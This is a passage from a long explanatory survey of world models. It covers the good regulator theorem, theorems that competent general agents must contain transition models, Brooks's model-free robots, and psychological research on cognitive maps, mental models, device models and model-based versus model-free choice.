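Abram Demski, whose posts gave the pointers problem its name, replies to Wentworth that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. People have lost things they valued when they came to understand the world better, and they have views about how to respond. Demski wants the AI to learn those views, and the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, so that it handles the ghosts in a way people would trust. This assumes that people's reflective views agree well enough to give an answer.

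Indeterminacy also matters less for some decisions than for others. In the dark corridor, the agent could keep every utility function that gives the middle a value between 0 and 1, and act whenever they all rank the same action highest. It would still walk to the right end. It would need further guidance only if it had to choose between the middle and a gamble on the two ends.

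## Whether competent action requires a world model

An agent without a world model would have nothing to translate when a better theory came along, but researchers have long disagreed about whether it could act well. Roboticists have built machines that navigate offices without storing a map, while several theorems imply that a successful agent must contain a model of its environment. The definitions of "success" and "model" vary between theorems, and much of the dispute depends on them.

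### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem appears in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. They argue as follows:

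1. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and the outcomes differ.
2. Always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not the best possible.
3. A best regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if the variation makes no difference to the outcome, and the simplest best regulator does not vary it at all.
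4. The response of the simplest best regulator is therefore a function of the system's state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, but it can be constant. For example, a regulator that can shut off a pipe can stop the flow whatever the pump is doing, so it can give the same response in every state. Richens and colleagues therefore do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. The regulator also observes the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Low entropy is not a sign of success in the ordinary sense either, since a house that is always freezing has a perfectly predictable temperature.

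John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) changes the regulator's task. The regulator first receives data about the system and can keep only a summary of the data. It then learns which of several games it is playing and has to respond. If any two different beliefs about the system call for different responses in at least one game, an optimal regulator's summary must distinguish them, so it must store everything the data reveal about the system's state.

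In the two-door problem, suppose the agent listens first, then learns the stakes, and can either open a door or walk away. If the prize is 10 and the penalty is 100, it should walk away whether its belief is 0.5 or 0.85, so it doesn't need to remember which belief it holds. If the penalty is 50, opening a door is worth 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 at a belief of 0.85 and −20 at a belief of 0.5. An agent that might face either penalty therefore has to remember its belief.

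In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues (2025) keep the single task but change the meaning of "model". They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates from sensory input. As in Minsky's definition, the observer is necessary. The theorem covers many more agents than Conant and Ashby's, including some that seem to have no model, but the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the regulator that shuts off the pipe as believing only that the pump is in some state or other.

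### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against internal models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He reasoned that a robot with working sensors can get information when it needs it, while a stored model takes effort to build and becomes wrong when someone moves a chair. His own robots got around ordinary offices using simple control layers that each connected sensing to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. None of them maintained a description of the room. Brooks concluded that explicit representations get in the way of simple intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model.

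A robot can only consult the parts of the world that its sensors reach. Looking at two closed doors doesn't reveal which one hides the tiger, and an agent that reacts only to the latest growl cannot wait until it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other. A robot also can't sense the result of an action until it has taken it. These limits mattered little to Brooks's robots, which had a few fixed purposes and could recover from most mistakes.

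Richens and colleagues acknowledge that later systems trained without explicit models, some of which handle a wide range of tasks, have largely supported Brooks's view. They also cite growing evidence that such systems may learn implicit models. Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals.

### Goals that reveal probabilities

Their environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent sees the state, and every state is reachable from every other. The machine that breaks with probability 0.1 at each step meets the last condition if its owner can repair it, but otherwise fails it because no action leads out of the broken state. The condition also excludes worlds with irreversible actions.

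The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, sometimes with a specified action, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal joins several lists with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs, or find an engineer and report the fault.

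The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal as input and selects one action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. This definition requires only competence and, unlike Savage's theorem, does not assume that the agent has consistent preferences.

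Suppose an observer wants to work out the machine's breakdown probability from the agent's choices alone. The observer sets a goal that requires 20 runs of the machine, with a repair after each breakdown. If the agent's opening move is "run", it succeeds if the machine breaks at most k times in the 20 runs that follow, and if its opening move is "repair", it succeeds if the machine breaks more than k times. The agent cannot influence the number of breakdowns, so its opening move is a bet on whether that number will exceed k.

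| k | Chance of at most k breakdowns | Chance of more than k | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Repair |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Repair |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Run |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | Run |

An optimal agent switches from "repair" to "run" at k = 2, which it would do only if the breakdown probability were between about 0.08 and 0.13. The observer can therefore infer this range without watching the machine. A less competent agent may switch at a different k. With δ = 0.4, for example, it could already choose "run" at k = 1, because 0.39 is more than 60% of 0.61.

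The full argument is:

1. For every state s, action a and next state s′, there are either-or goals of this kind, and the better branch depends only on P(s′ | s, a).
2. A competent agent cannot choose a branch that is much less likely to succeed than the other.
3. The point at which the agent switches branches therefore limits the possible values of P(s′ | s, a).
4. An observer who repeats the procedure for every transition obtains an approximate transition function.

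Richens and colleagues conclude that any such agent must have learned a world model, in their sense of an approximate transition function.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the observer's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each run adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so 50 runs require a depth of n = 101. With δ = 0.1, the bound gives:

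| True probability | Largest possible error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 150% |

Competence guarantees little knowledge of rare events, including rare disasters. In the last row, the error can exceed the probability itself. If the machine breaks on only 1% of runs, the chance of no breakdown in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that thought breakdowns were impossible would therefore always choose the better branch, as it would for any goal of up to 68 runs. The bound falls to half the true probability only if the agent can handle goals about 880 sub-goals deep.

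Greater goal depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 901 has the same error bound as one with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on the shortest records to 0.034 for those trained on the longest. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, but the procedure still worked well on average.

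These agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the records, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained by a model-free method acquires one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can only achieve goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent has to achieve every goal immediately after its first action, even optimal choices put no limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to each set of states. Its choices would be equally good if all actions had the same effect, and in that case a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

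The agent's choices do reveal how the probabilities compare. If its goal is to break the machine and it chooses to run the machine rather than repair it, running must be at least as likely as repairing to break it. But the observer cannot tell whether the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0 or 0.9 and 0.8. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this result with the weakness of the good regulator theorem: a constant policy may be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when a goal requires coordination over many steps.

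### Causes and counterfactuals

An agent can be competent at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing all of the environment's causal structure. For example, to plan around tomorrow's weather and barometer reading, it needs to know their joint probabilities given today's state and its action, but not which one causes the other.

An agent needs that knowledge if someone might force the needle to a particular reading. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which does well across a sufficiently large set of such interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Combining the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

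Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery under either of two treatments. The transition probabilities are the same whether one hidden factor decides both results or a separate factor decides each, so they do not determine whether a patient who recovered under one treatment would have recovered under the other. Karni's states specify this, so they contain more information than any of these procedures can recover.

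### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption. An agent that chooses every opening move by tossing a fair coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate on each either-or goal, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate δ below one half. The error bound still shrinks towards zero as the goals become deeper, but it is looser. For 50 runs, a true probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

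Simpler goals can give better estimates. Written out in full, an either-or goal with 20 runs lists all 2²⁰ sequences of results, about a million. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the machine breaks on the next run" and "the machine survives the next s runs". If the breakdown probability is 0.1, an optimal agent chooses survival up to s = 21, where the chance of survival is 0.109, and breakdown from s = 22, where the chance of survival is 0.098. The switch shows that the breakdown probability is between about 0.099 and 0.103, a much narrower range than the earlier goals gave at a similar depth.

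Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that do not see the state. The result holds even if all states look the same and the agent never knows where it is, because the goals have no deadline. After its opening move, the agent can act at random and will still eventually complete the required number of tries, so it only has to know which branch is more likely to succeed.

This extension depends on goals that refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to observations, and every state produces the same observation, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, since acting at random would no longer be optimal.

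Nayebi considers goals that refer to observations, where the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain sequence of actions. The correct choice in an even bet shows only whether the observation is more likely than not. For example, the probability that the next growl will come from the left is 0.745 after one growl from the left and 0.83 after two, but the correct bet is the same in both cases. Nayebi proves that in some environments the correct answers to all possible even bets do not determine the probabilities.

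The remedy resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for measuring utility. The agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the observer varies that chance. If the agent is optimal and faces ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the typical error of the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

In Nayebi's theorems, the agent also needs to do well only on average over the test goals, and it may randomise. Averaging is closer to how people evaluate real systems, and it fits the experiment in which agents failed completely at some goals. However, the guarantee is weaker, and an agent with a good average may know nothing about a few transitions. When the agent sees the state, one part of the bound on the average error shrinks as the number of tries grows, but another part is proportional to the agent's average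 shortfall and does not shrink.

### What an agent has to remember

Kaelbling and colleagues' belief states are sufficient for acting well when the state is hidden. Nayebi proves that some of the distinctions belief states make are also necessary. For example, the histories "left, left" and "right, right, right, left" both end with a growl from the left, but the next growl will come from the left with probability 0.83 after the first history and 0.17 after the second. An agent that remembers only the last growl has to bet the same way in both cases, and whichever way it bets, its success rate is on average about 40% below the best possible rate. A competent agent therefore needs a memory that separates the two histories, though it can merge any histories that the tests never require it to distinguish.

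*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. In the paper's test environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm. In half the cases, the controls for moving up and down are swapped.

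| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past forward | 75% or 78%, depending on its inputs |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent could reach 50% by always committing to one arm, but the agent without memory often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. A recurrent network given information about the controls also succeeded only 78% of the time, so the hidden setting may not be the main reason the recurrent agents fell short.

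Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict the setting from each agent's internal activity. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and returned, the predictions were right at least 97% of the time, while accuracy for the agent without memory stayed at 50%.

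A further theorem gives a condition under which someone can reconstruct transition probabilities from the memory. The memory must contain enough information to estimate the value of every action for a range of one-step goals. The result follows largely from this condition, because if the goal is to be in state s′ at the next step, the value of an action is P(s′ | s, a). A memory that determines all such values therefore already determines the transition function.

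### Recoverable models and models in use

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from an agent's policy. As they acknowledge, this does not show that the agent uses those probabilities to plan, or what the agent knows about its environment.

An operator could follow a printed card. For goals with 20 runs of the machine, the card lists "repair" as the opening move when k is 0 or 1, and "run" when k is 2 to 20. A reader can infer from the card that the breakdown probability is between 0.08 and 0.13, but that probability is not on the card, and the operator does not need it. Li and colleagues would presumably object to calling the card a model, for the same reason they object to the tic-tac-toe table.

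A defender of the theorem can reply that the information must come from the agent's choices, because the procedure is the same for every agent and environment and has no other source of information about the machine. This answers the worry, raised by Minsky's definition, that the observer's decoder supplies the model. It does not show that the agent has the information in a form it can use for anything else.

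Another reply is that no card could cover every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of limited size must compute its answers. This makes a compact internal model plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, and a card could hold those. An agent that computes its answers also need not use transition probabilities to do so.

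The operator and an agent that plans with a model adapt differently when the environment changes. Suppose the machine wears out and its breakdown probability rises to 0.2. The correct opening move is now "repair" up to k = 3. Like the owner facing a new repair price, the agent that plans with a model only has to change one number, while the operator needs a new card for each kind of goal. Their choices may be identical before the change, and the theorem cannot distinguish them because it applies to a fixed policy. Telling them apart requires changing the agent's environment and watching how it adapts, or examining its internal workings.

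Richens and colleagues infer from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that AI designers therefore have less reason to avoid explicit models. The theorem does imply that a general agent must acquire the information in a transition function, but it leaves open whether the agent does so by training an explicit model or as a by-product of learning values for many goals. The theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots, because each had only a few goals, and an agent with a few goals can often succeed with far less information.

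## Mental models in psychology

Psychologists have long looked for world models in rats and people, often calling them "mental models". The term has three main uses, which require different parts of a decision model.

| Use | States | Actions | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of one's surroundings (Craik, Tolman) | Places or situations | Moves the organism could make | Assumed but not defined |
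| A model used in reasoning (Johnson-Laird) | Possibilities that fit what someone knows | Usually none | None |
| A model of a device (Gentner and Stevens, Norman) | Conditions of the device, including hidden ones | Operating the controls | The user's goal, which lies outside the model |

### Small-scale models and cognitive maps

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik described thinking as three steps in which a person translates part of the world into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into an action or a prediction. The symbols need not look like what they stand for. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines several oscillations as the tides do. The commutative diagram describes the same structural correspondence, with one path following the sea itself to tomorrow's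 tide and the other predicting that tide by running Kelvin's machine.

Craik's "small-scale model" included the organism's own possible actions as well as external reality, so that the organism could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. This requires states, actions, a transition function and some valuation to define "best". Craik defined none of these exactly, so his proposal is compatible with almost every formalism described so far.

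In 1930 the psychologist Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. The third group made many errors until then, but a day later it made about as few as the group that had always found food. The rats had evidently learned the layout before they had anything to gain from it.

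A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero could not have done this. Without rewards its estimates stay at zero, and the first reward changes only the estimate for the last step before the food. That change would then spread backwards through the maze over many runs. A rat that has already learned the transition function only needs to add the food to its valuation.

Tolman also argued in 1948 that rats form cognitive maps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his evidence, rats that have learned a maze can take shortcuts they have never walked. This requires more than a record of past transitions. Suppose a rat has always reached the food by going three metres east and then four metres north. Its record has no entry for the diagonal, but if it represents each place by two coordinates, it can work out that the food is five metres away in a straight line, and it can do the same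 for any other pair of places. Saying that a rat has a cognitive map in this sense is therefore a claim about which variables describe the states. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for learning without reward, because Tolman's best-known shortcut experiment had a lamp near the food and some rats may have headed for the light.

People can also find their way without a consistent map. William Warren and colleagues (2017) tested people in a virtual maze containing "wormholes", which moved walkers to another part of the maze and rotated them without their noticing. No flat map can represent such a maze, but people learned it, took shortcuts that fitted the wormholes, and did not realise the layout was impossible. Warren and colleagues concluded that spatial knowledge resembles a graph of places, with rough distances and angles along the paths between them. Formally, this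 graph is a transition function with some local geometry but no common set of coordinates.

### Possibilities without actions

Philip Johnson-Laird developed the second use in *Mental Models* (1983). In his theory, people build models from what they perceive or are told, and reason by manipulating these models instead of applying rules of logic. Each model represents one possibility. To save effort, people normally represent only what is true in that possibility.

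This shortcut should produce predictable mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of these two statements about a hand of cards is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is no king in the hand, there is an ace.

You then learn that there is a king. Most people conclude that there is also an ace. The table shows why this is wrong. In it, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

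| Hand | First statement | Second statement | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | True | True | No |
| King, no ace | False | True | Yes |
| Ace, no king | True | True | No |
| Neither | True | False | Yes |

The complete models are the second and fourth rows, so there cannot be an ace. But someone who imagines each statement being true, and forgets that the other must then be false, will think of the two hands that the problem rules out, "king and ace" and "ace, no king".

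Johnson-Laird and Fabien Savary (1999) found such errors in three experiments that used "or else" to connect the two statements. Even if "or else" is read as allowing both statements to be true, we still cannot infer from the king whether there is an ace, because every hand in the table is then possible.

In one problem, Yevgeniya Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000) told people explicitly that exactly one of three statements was true: there is a king or an ace or both; there is a queen or an ace or both; there is a jack or a ten or both. Nearly everyone said that an ace was possible, although an ace would make the first two statements true. People made fewer errors when the experimenters told them to check their conclusions against the condition that only one statement was true.

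The main rival to mental model theory is mental logic, developed by Martin Braine, David O'Brien and Lance Rips among others. It holds that people reason by applying rules such as "from 'if p then q' and p, infer q". Valid rules cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a defender has to attribute the errors to people misunderstanding the premises. If they took both statements about the king to be true, the ace would follow. The same misunderstanding would explain the errors in the second problem. This explanation is less plausible when people are told explicitly that one premise is true and one is false, and Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found the errors in that case too.

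Better evidence against mental logic comes from problems that need the same derivation but a different number of models. In one table setting, the cup is to the right of the plate, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the knife is in front of the spoon and the fork is in front of the plate. Only one layout fits this description. If the plate is instead to the right of the cup, the cup may be on either side of the spoon, so two layouts fit. The knife is to the left of the fork in all three layouts, and the proof doesn't depend on where the cup is. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird (1989) nevertheless found that people did better on problems with one layout than on problems with two.

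A third account, associated with Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, treats everyday reasoning as probabilistic. On this account, "If there is a king, there is an ace" means that an ace is likely given a king. This explains why people give up conclusions that logic would require them to keep. Byrne (1989) told people that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Given only these premises, 96% of answers were that she would study late. The figure fell to 38% when Byrne added that if the library stays open, the student will study late. The extra premise makes it easy to think of the library being closed, which lowers the probability of the conclusion. Byrne explained the result with mental models, in which a closed library is an additional possibility to represent.

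The probabilistic account is less able to explain people's answers to the king and ace problem. Suppose each statement is equally likely to be the true one, and a false "if" statement means that the ace is unlikely. The probability of an ace given a king is then about one half, which is too low to justify people's confidence in their answers.

All three accounts can use the same formal states. "King" and "ace" are two-valued variables, and each hand is an assignment of values to them. But a mental model may assign values to only some of the variables, and an ordinary assignment cannot distinguish "there is no king" from "I have not thought about the king". Adding a third value for "not represented" allows this distinction, but does not explain why people find some sets of possibilities harder to think about than others.

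*Business World Model* (2026) suggests that cognitive maps and mental models can both count as world models. Johnson-Laird's models represent the environment, but most have no actions, transitions or valuations. For example, a person who has worked out which hands of cards are possible still needs probabilities and stakes to decide whether to bet on an ace.

### Models of devices

Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited another book called *Mental Models*, also published in 1983, on people's beliefs about how physical systems work. In his chapter, Donald Norman distinguishes the device, the designer's or teacher's account of it, the user's mental model of it, and the psychologist's description of that mental model. A mismatch between the device and the user's mental model causes errors in use. If the psychologist's description doesn't match the user's mental model, the error is the psychologist's.

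Norman found that users' models were incomplete and unstable, and that people confused similar devices. Several people he watched using calculators pressed the "clear" key more times than necessary. This may be sensible for someone who is unsure of the transition function, because an extra press takes almost no effort and a leftover number could make the next calculation wrong.

The anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) described two common theories of how a home thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace runs at the same rate whenever it is on. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like a tap or an accelerator pedal. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used the valve theory.

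Let x be the room's temperature, u the setting and x′ the temperature ten minutes later. With made-up numbers, the two transition functions could be:

feedback: x′ = x + 1 if x < u, otherwise x′ = x

valve: x′ = x + 0.2 × (u − x)

The feedback function leaves out the slight cooling between bursts of heat. The table shows what each theory predicts for a room that starts at 15°C.

| Steps | Feedback, dial at 20 | Feedback, dial at 30 | Valve, dial at 20 | Valve, dial at 30 |
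|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 19.5 | 28.4 |

Suppose two people both want the room at 20°C as soon as possible. They agree about the states, the actions and the valuation. The one who holds the feedback theory should set the dial to 20 and leave it there. The one who holds the valve theory should turn it to 30 and return it to 20 after two steps.

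With an ordinary furnace, the second person's mistake may do no harm. The room is at 17°C after two steps instead of 20.4°C, but it still reaches the target after five steps if someone turns the dial back to 20. The mistake becomes a problem if nobody turns the dial back.

Kempton also defended the valve theory on practical grounds. A warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, so turning the heat down at night saves fuel. People who hold the valve theory expect this saving, but some who hold the feedback theory believe that reheating the house in the morning cancels it. The feedback function above is closer to how the furnace works, but it has no variable for fuel, so it cannot be used to predict whether the lower setting saves any.

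Writing a device model as a transition function also leaves out where the model came from. Dedre and Donald Gentner (1983) found that people who pictured electric current as flowing water did better on problems about combining batteries, while those who pictured it as a moving crowd did better on problems about resistors. The analogy determines which predictions a person finds easy and how they extend them to an unfamiliar circuit, so two people whose transition functions agree on every familiar device may make different predictions about a new one.

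### Planning and reinforcement in the same person

These studies infer models from errors and explanations. Reinforcement-learning researchers have instead designed tasks in which a person who plans with a transition function will choose differently from one who repeats actions that have been rewarded. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* formalises the best known of these tasks as three states with two actions each. The first choice leads to one of two second-stage states, where a second choice may earn money.

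In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people played 201 rounds of this game in a brain scanner. Each first-stage option led to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. These probabilities never changed, but the chances of winning money in the second stage drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

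Suppose a player chooses option A, arrives by chance in the state that usually follows option B, and wins. Reinforcement makes A more attractive because it came before the win. A player who plans should instead be more inclined to choose B, because B leads to that state more reliably.

| What happened after choosing A | Reinforcement favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, win | A | A |
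| Unusual state, win | A | B |
| Usual state, no win | B | B |
| Unusual state, no win | B | A |

The second row is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the player values each second-stage state at 0.5, and the win raises the value of the unusual state to 0.75. Option A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and option B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or unusual. When the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% for planning and 61% for reinforcement. The mixture was also the best fit for an estimated 48% of the population, more than any other type, compared with 18% for reinforcement alone.

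Researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum to reinforcement learning without a model. Daw and colleagues' brain scans unexpectedly showed that this activity reflected predictions made both with and without a model, and that the model-based predictions were reflected more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. They took this as evidence against a separate learning system that doesn't use the task's structure.

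### Whether the mixture is a misunderstanding

The table assumes that a player who plans has the right transition function. But a player might take every unusual transition as a sign that the two options have swapped destinations. If this player chooses A, reaches the unusual state and wins, they will choose A again, believing that A now leads there. If they lose, they will choose B to avoid that state. These choices match the reinforcement column, even though the player is planning with a wrong model.

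Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the evidence for a mixture comes from confusion of this kind. They tested 45 people across two versions of the task, explaining the rules through a story that gave a physical reason for the unusual transitions, such as travel by magic carpet in one version. People given these instructions chose mainly as planners would, with little if any sign of simple reinforcement. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare say they had expected the story to reduce confusion but not to remove the evidence of reinforcement. They also used simulations to show that agents planning with wrong models can look like mixtures, and found signs that many people misunderstand the task.

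A preregistered replication with 59 people used the magic-carpet story and again found a mixture. Excluding participants who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. For another 59 people, each option stayed in the same position on the screen and so always required the same hand movement. In this group, wins had a somewhat stronger direct effect on the next choice, as expected if part of the behaviour is habit, but the fitted planning weights did not differ reliably between the groups.

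Better instructions increase planning, though they do not always eliminate reinforcement. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) used a more complex task and at first told people nothing about its structure. Early choices followed reinforcement, and only a minority of people began to plan with experience. Planning increased strongly once the experimenters explained the structure, both in healthy people and in people with obsessive-compulsive and other disorders. People may also balance planning and reinforcement according to the demands of the environment, as Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude from another two-stage task in *When models matter*.

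All these studies share the limitation that someone's choices can be sensitive to the transition probabilities without showing that the person thinks through the possible futures one step at a time.

### Storing where one will end up

The successor representation is a way to get much of the benefit of planning without doing this. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993. For each pair of states, the agent stores the number of future visits to s′ that it should expect after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. In the notation of *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, for a policy π,

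M^π(s, s′) = E[Σ_t γ^t × (1 if s_t = s′, otherwise 0)], starting from s_0 = s

If the reward depends only on the state, the value of s is then a simple sum:

V^π(s) = Σ_{s′} M^π(s, s′) R(s′)

If the machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and is never repaired, then with a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that starts out working spends an expected 5.26 discounted steps working and 4.74 broken. If each working step earns 1, the machine is worth 5.26. If the payment doubles, the owner can find the new value immediately by multiplying the same 5.26 by 2.

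But if the breakdown probability rises to 0.2, the correct number of working steps falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57. An owner who has stored 5.26 will overvalue the machine until enough experience corrects the number. The stored visits also depend on the owner's policy, so they become wrong if the owner starts repairing the machine.

The two-step task cannot distinguish this method from full planning, because only its rewards change. An experiment with 58 people was designed to tell the two apart. In each of 20 games, people learned that two starting pictures led through two middle pictures to final pictures with different rewards. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, where either the rewards or the transitions between the middle and final pictures were swapped. Finally, they said which starting picture they now preferred.

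| Method | Adjusts to swapped rewards | Adjusts to swapped transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Full planning | Yes | Yes |

People adjusted to both changes, but more to the swapped rewards than to the swapped transitions. They also answered more slowly after the transitions changed. A combination of the successor representation and full planning fits these results. Stored values, full planning and fixed mixtures of the two all fail to predict the difference in adjustment, and the successor representation alone wrongly predicts no adjustment to swapped transitions. A second experiment, in which people chose their own routes through the rooms of a castle, confirmed the difference in adjustment.

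An agent can learn expected visits without any reward, so this method might also explain what Tolman's rats learned before there was food in the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models such learning this way. How people acquire the representation is less clear. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, researchers have often assumed a particular learning rule without knowing whether people use it.

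### Choosing what to represent

All of these methods take the states and transitions of the task as fixed. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people first choose a simplified version of the task, which they call a construal, and then plan with it. A task contains a number of cause-effect relations φ_i, such as "this obstacle blocks movement". A construal c is a subset of them, and its transition function is their product, rescaled to give probabilities:

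P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π_{i in c} φ_i(s′ | s, a)

Let π_c be the best plan according to the construal. Its utility U(π_c) is what the plan achieves in the real task, and the value of the representation is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where |c| is the number of relations included. The states, actions and utility function stay the same, so a construal simplifies only the transition function. This resembles value equivalence, with an explicit price for each detail.

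Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. Obstacle A blocks the direct route. Obstacle B blocks a short detour on the left, which leaves a 14-step detour on the right. Obstacle C is in a distant corner. If the plan leaves out an obstacle on the player's route, the player stays stuck at that obstacle.

| Obstacles represented | Plan | Utility in the real maze | Value of the representation |
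|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct route, stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | Left detour, stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | Right detour | −13.1 | −15.1 |
| A, B and C | Right detour | −13.1 | −16.1 |

The best construal includes A and B. It includes B even though the player never goes near it, because B is the reason for going right.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles the theory predicted they would represent. Another experiment used mazes with obstacles like B, which matter to the plan but lie far from the best path. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence.

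People may remember an obstacle because it stands out or because they passed it, so Ho and colleagues also tested two groups that did not have to plan. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns but had an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail of markers along an earlier player's route. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for both groups' answers. It also helped when the analysis included ten other predictors, such as distance from the path and the by-products of ordinary search. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to inspect the ones that the theory included.

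These results describe what people represent but don't explain how they choose it. Calculating the theory's predictions requires solving the maze for each of the 128 subsets of seven obstacles, which takes more computation than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say that this calculation is not meant to describe the mental process. People must have a less demanding way to guess which details will matter, and they will sometimes guess wrong.

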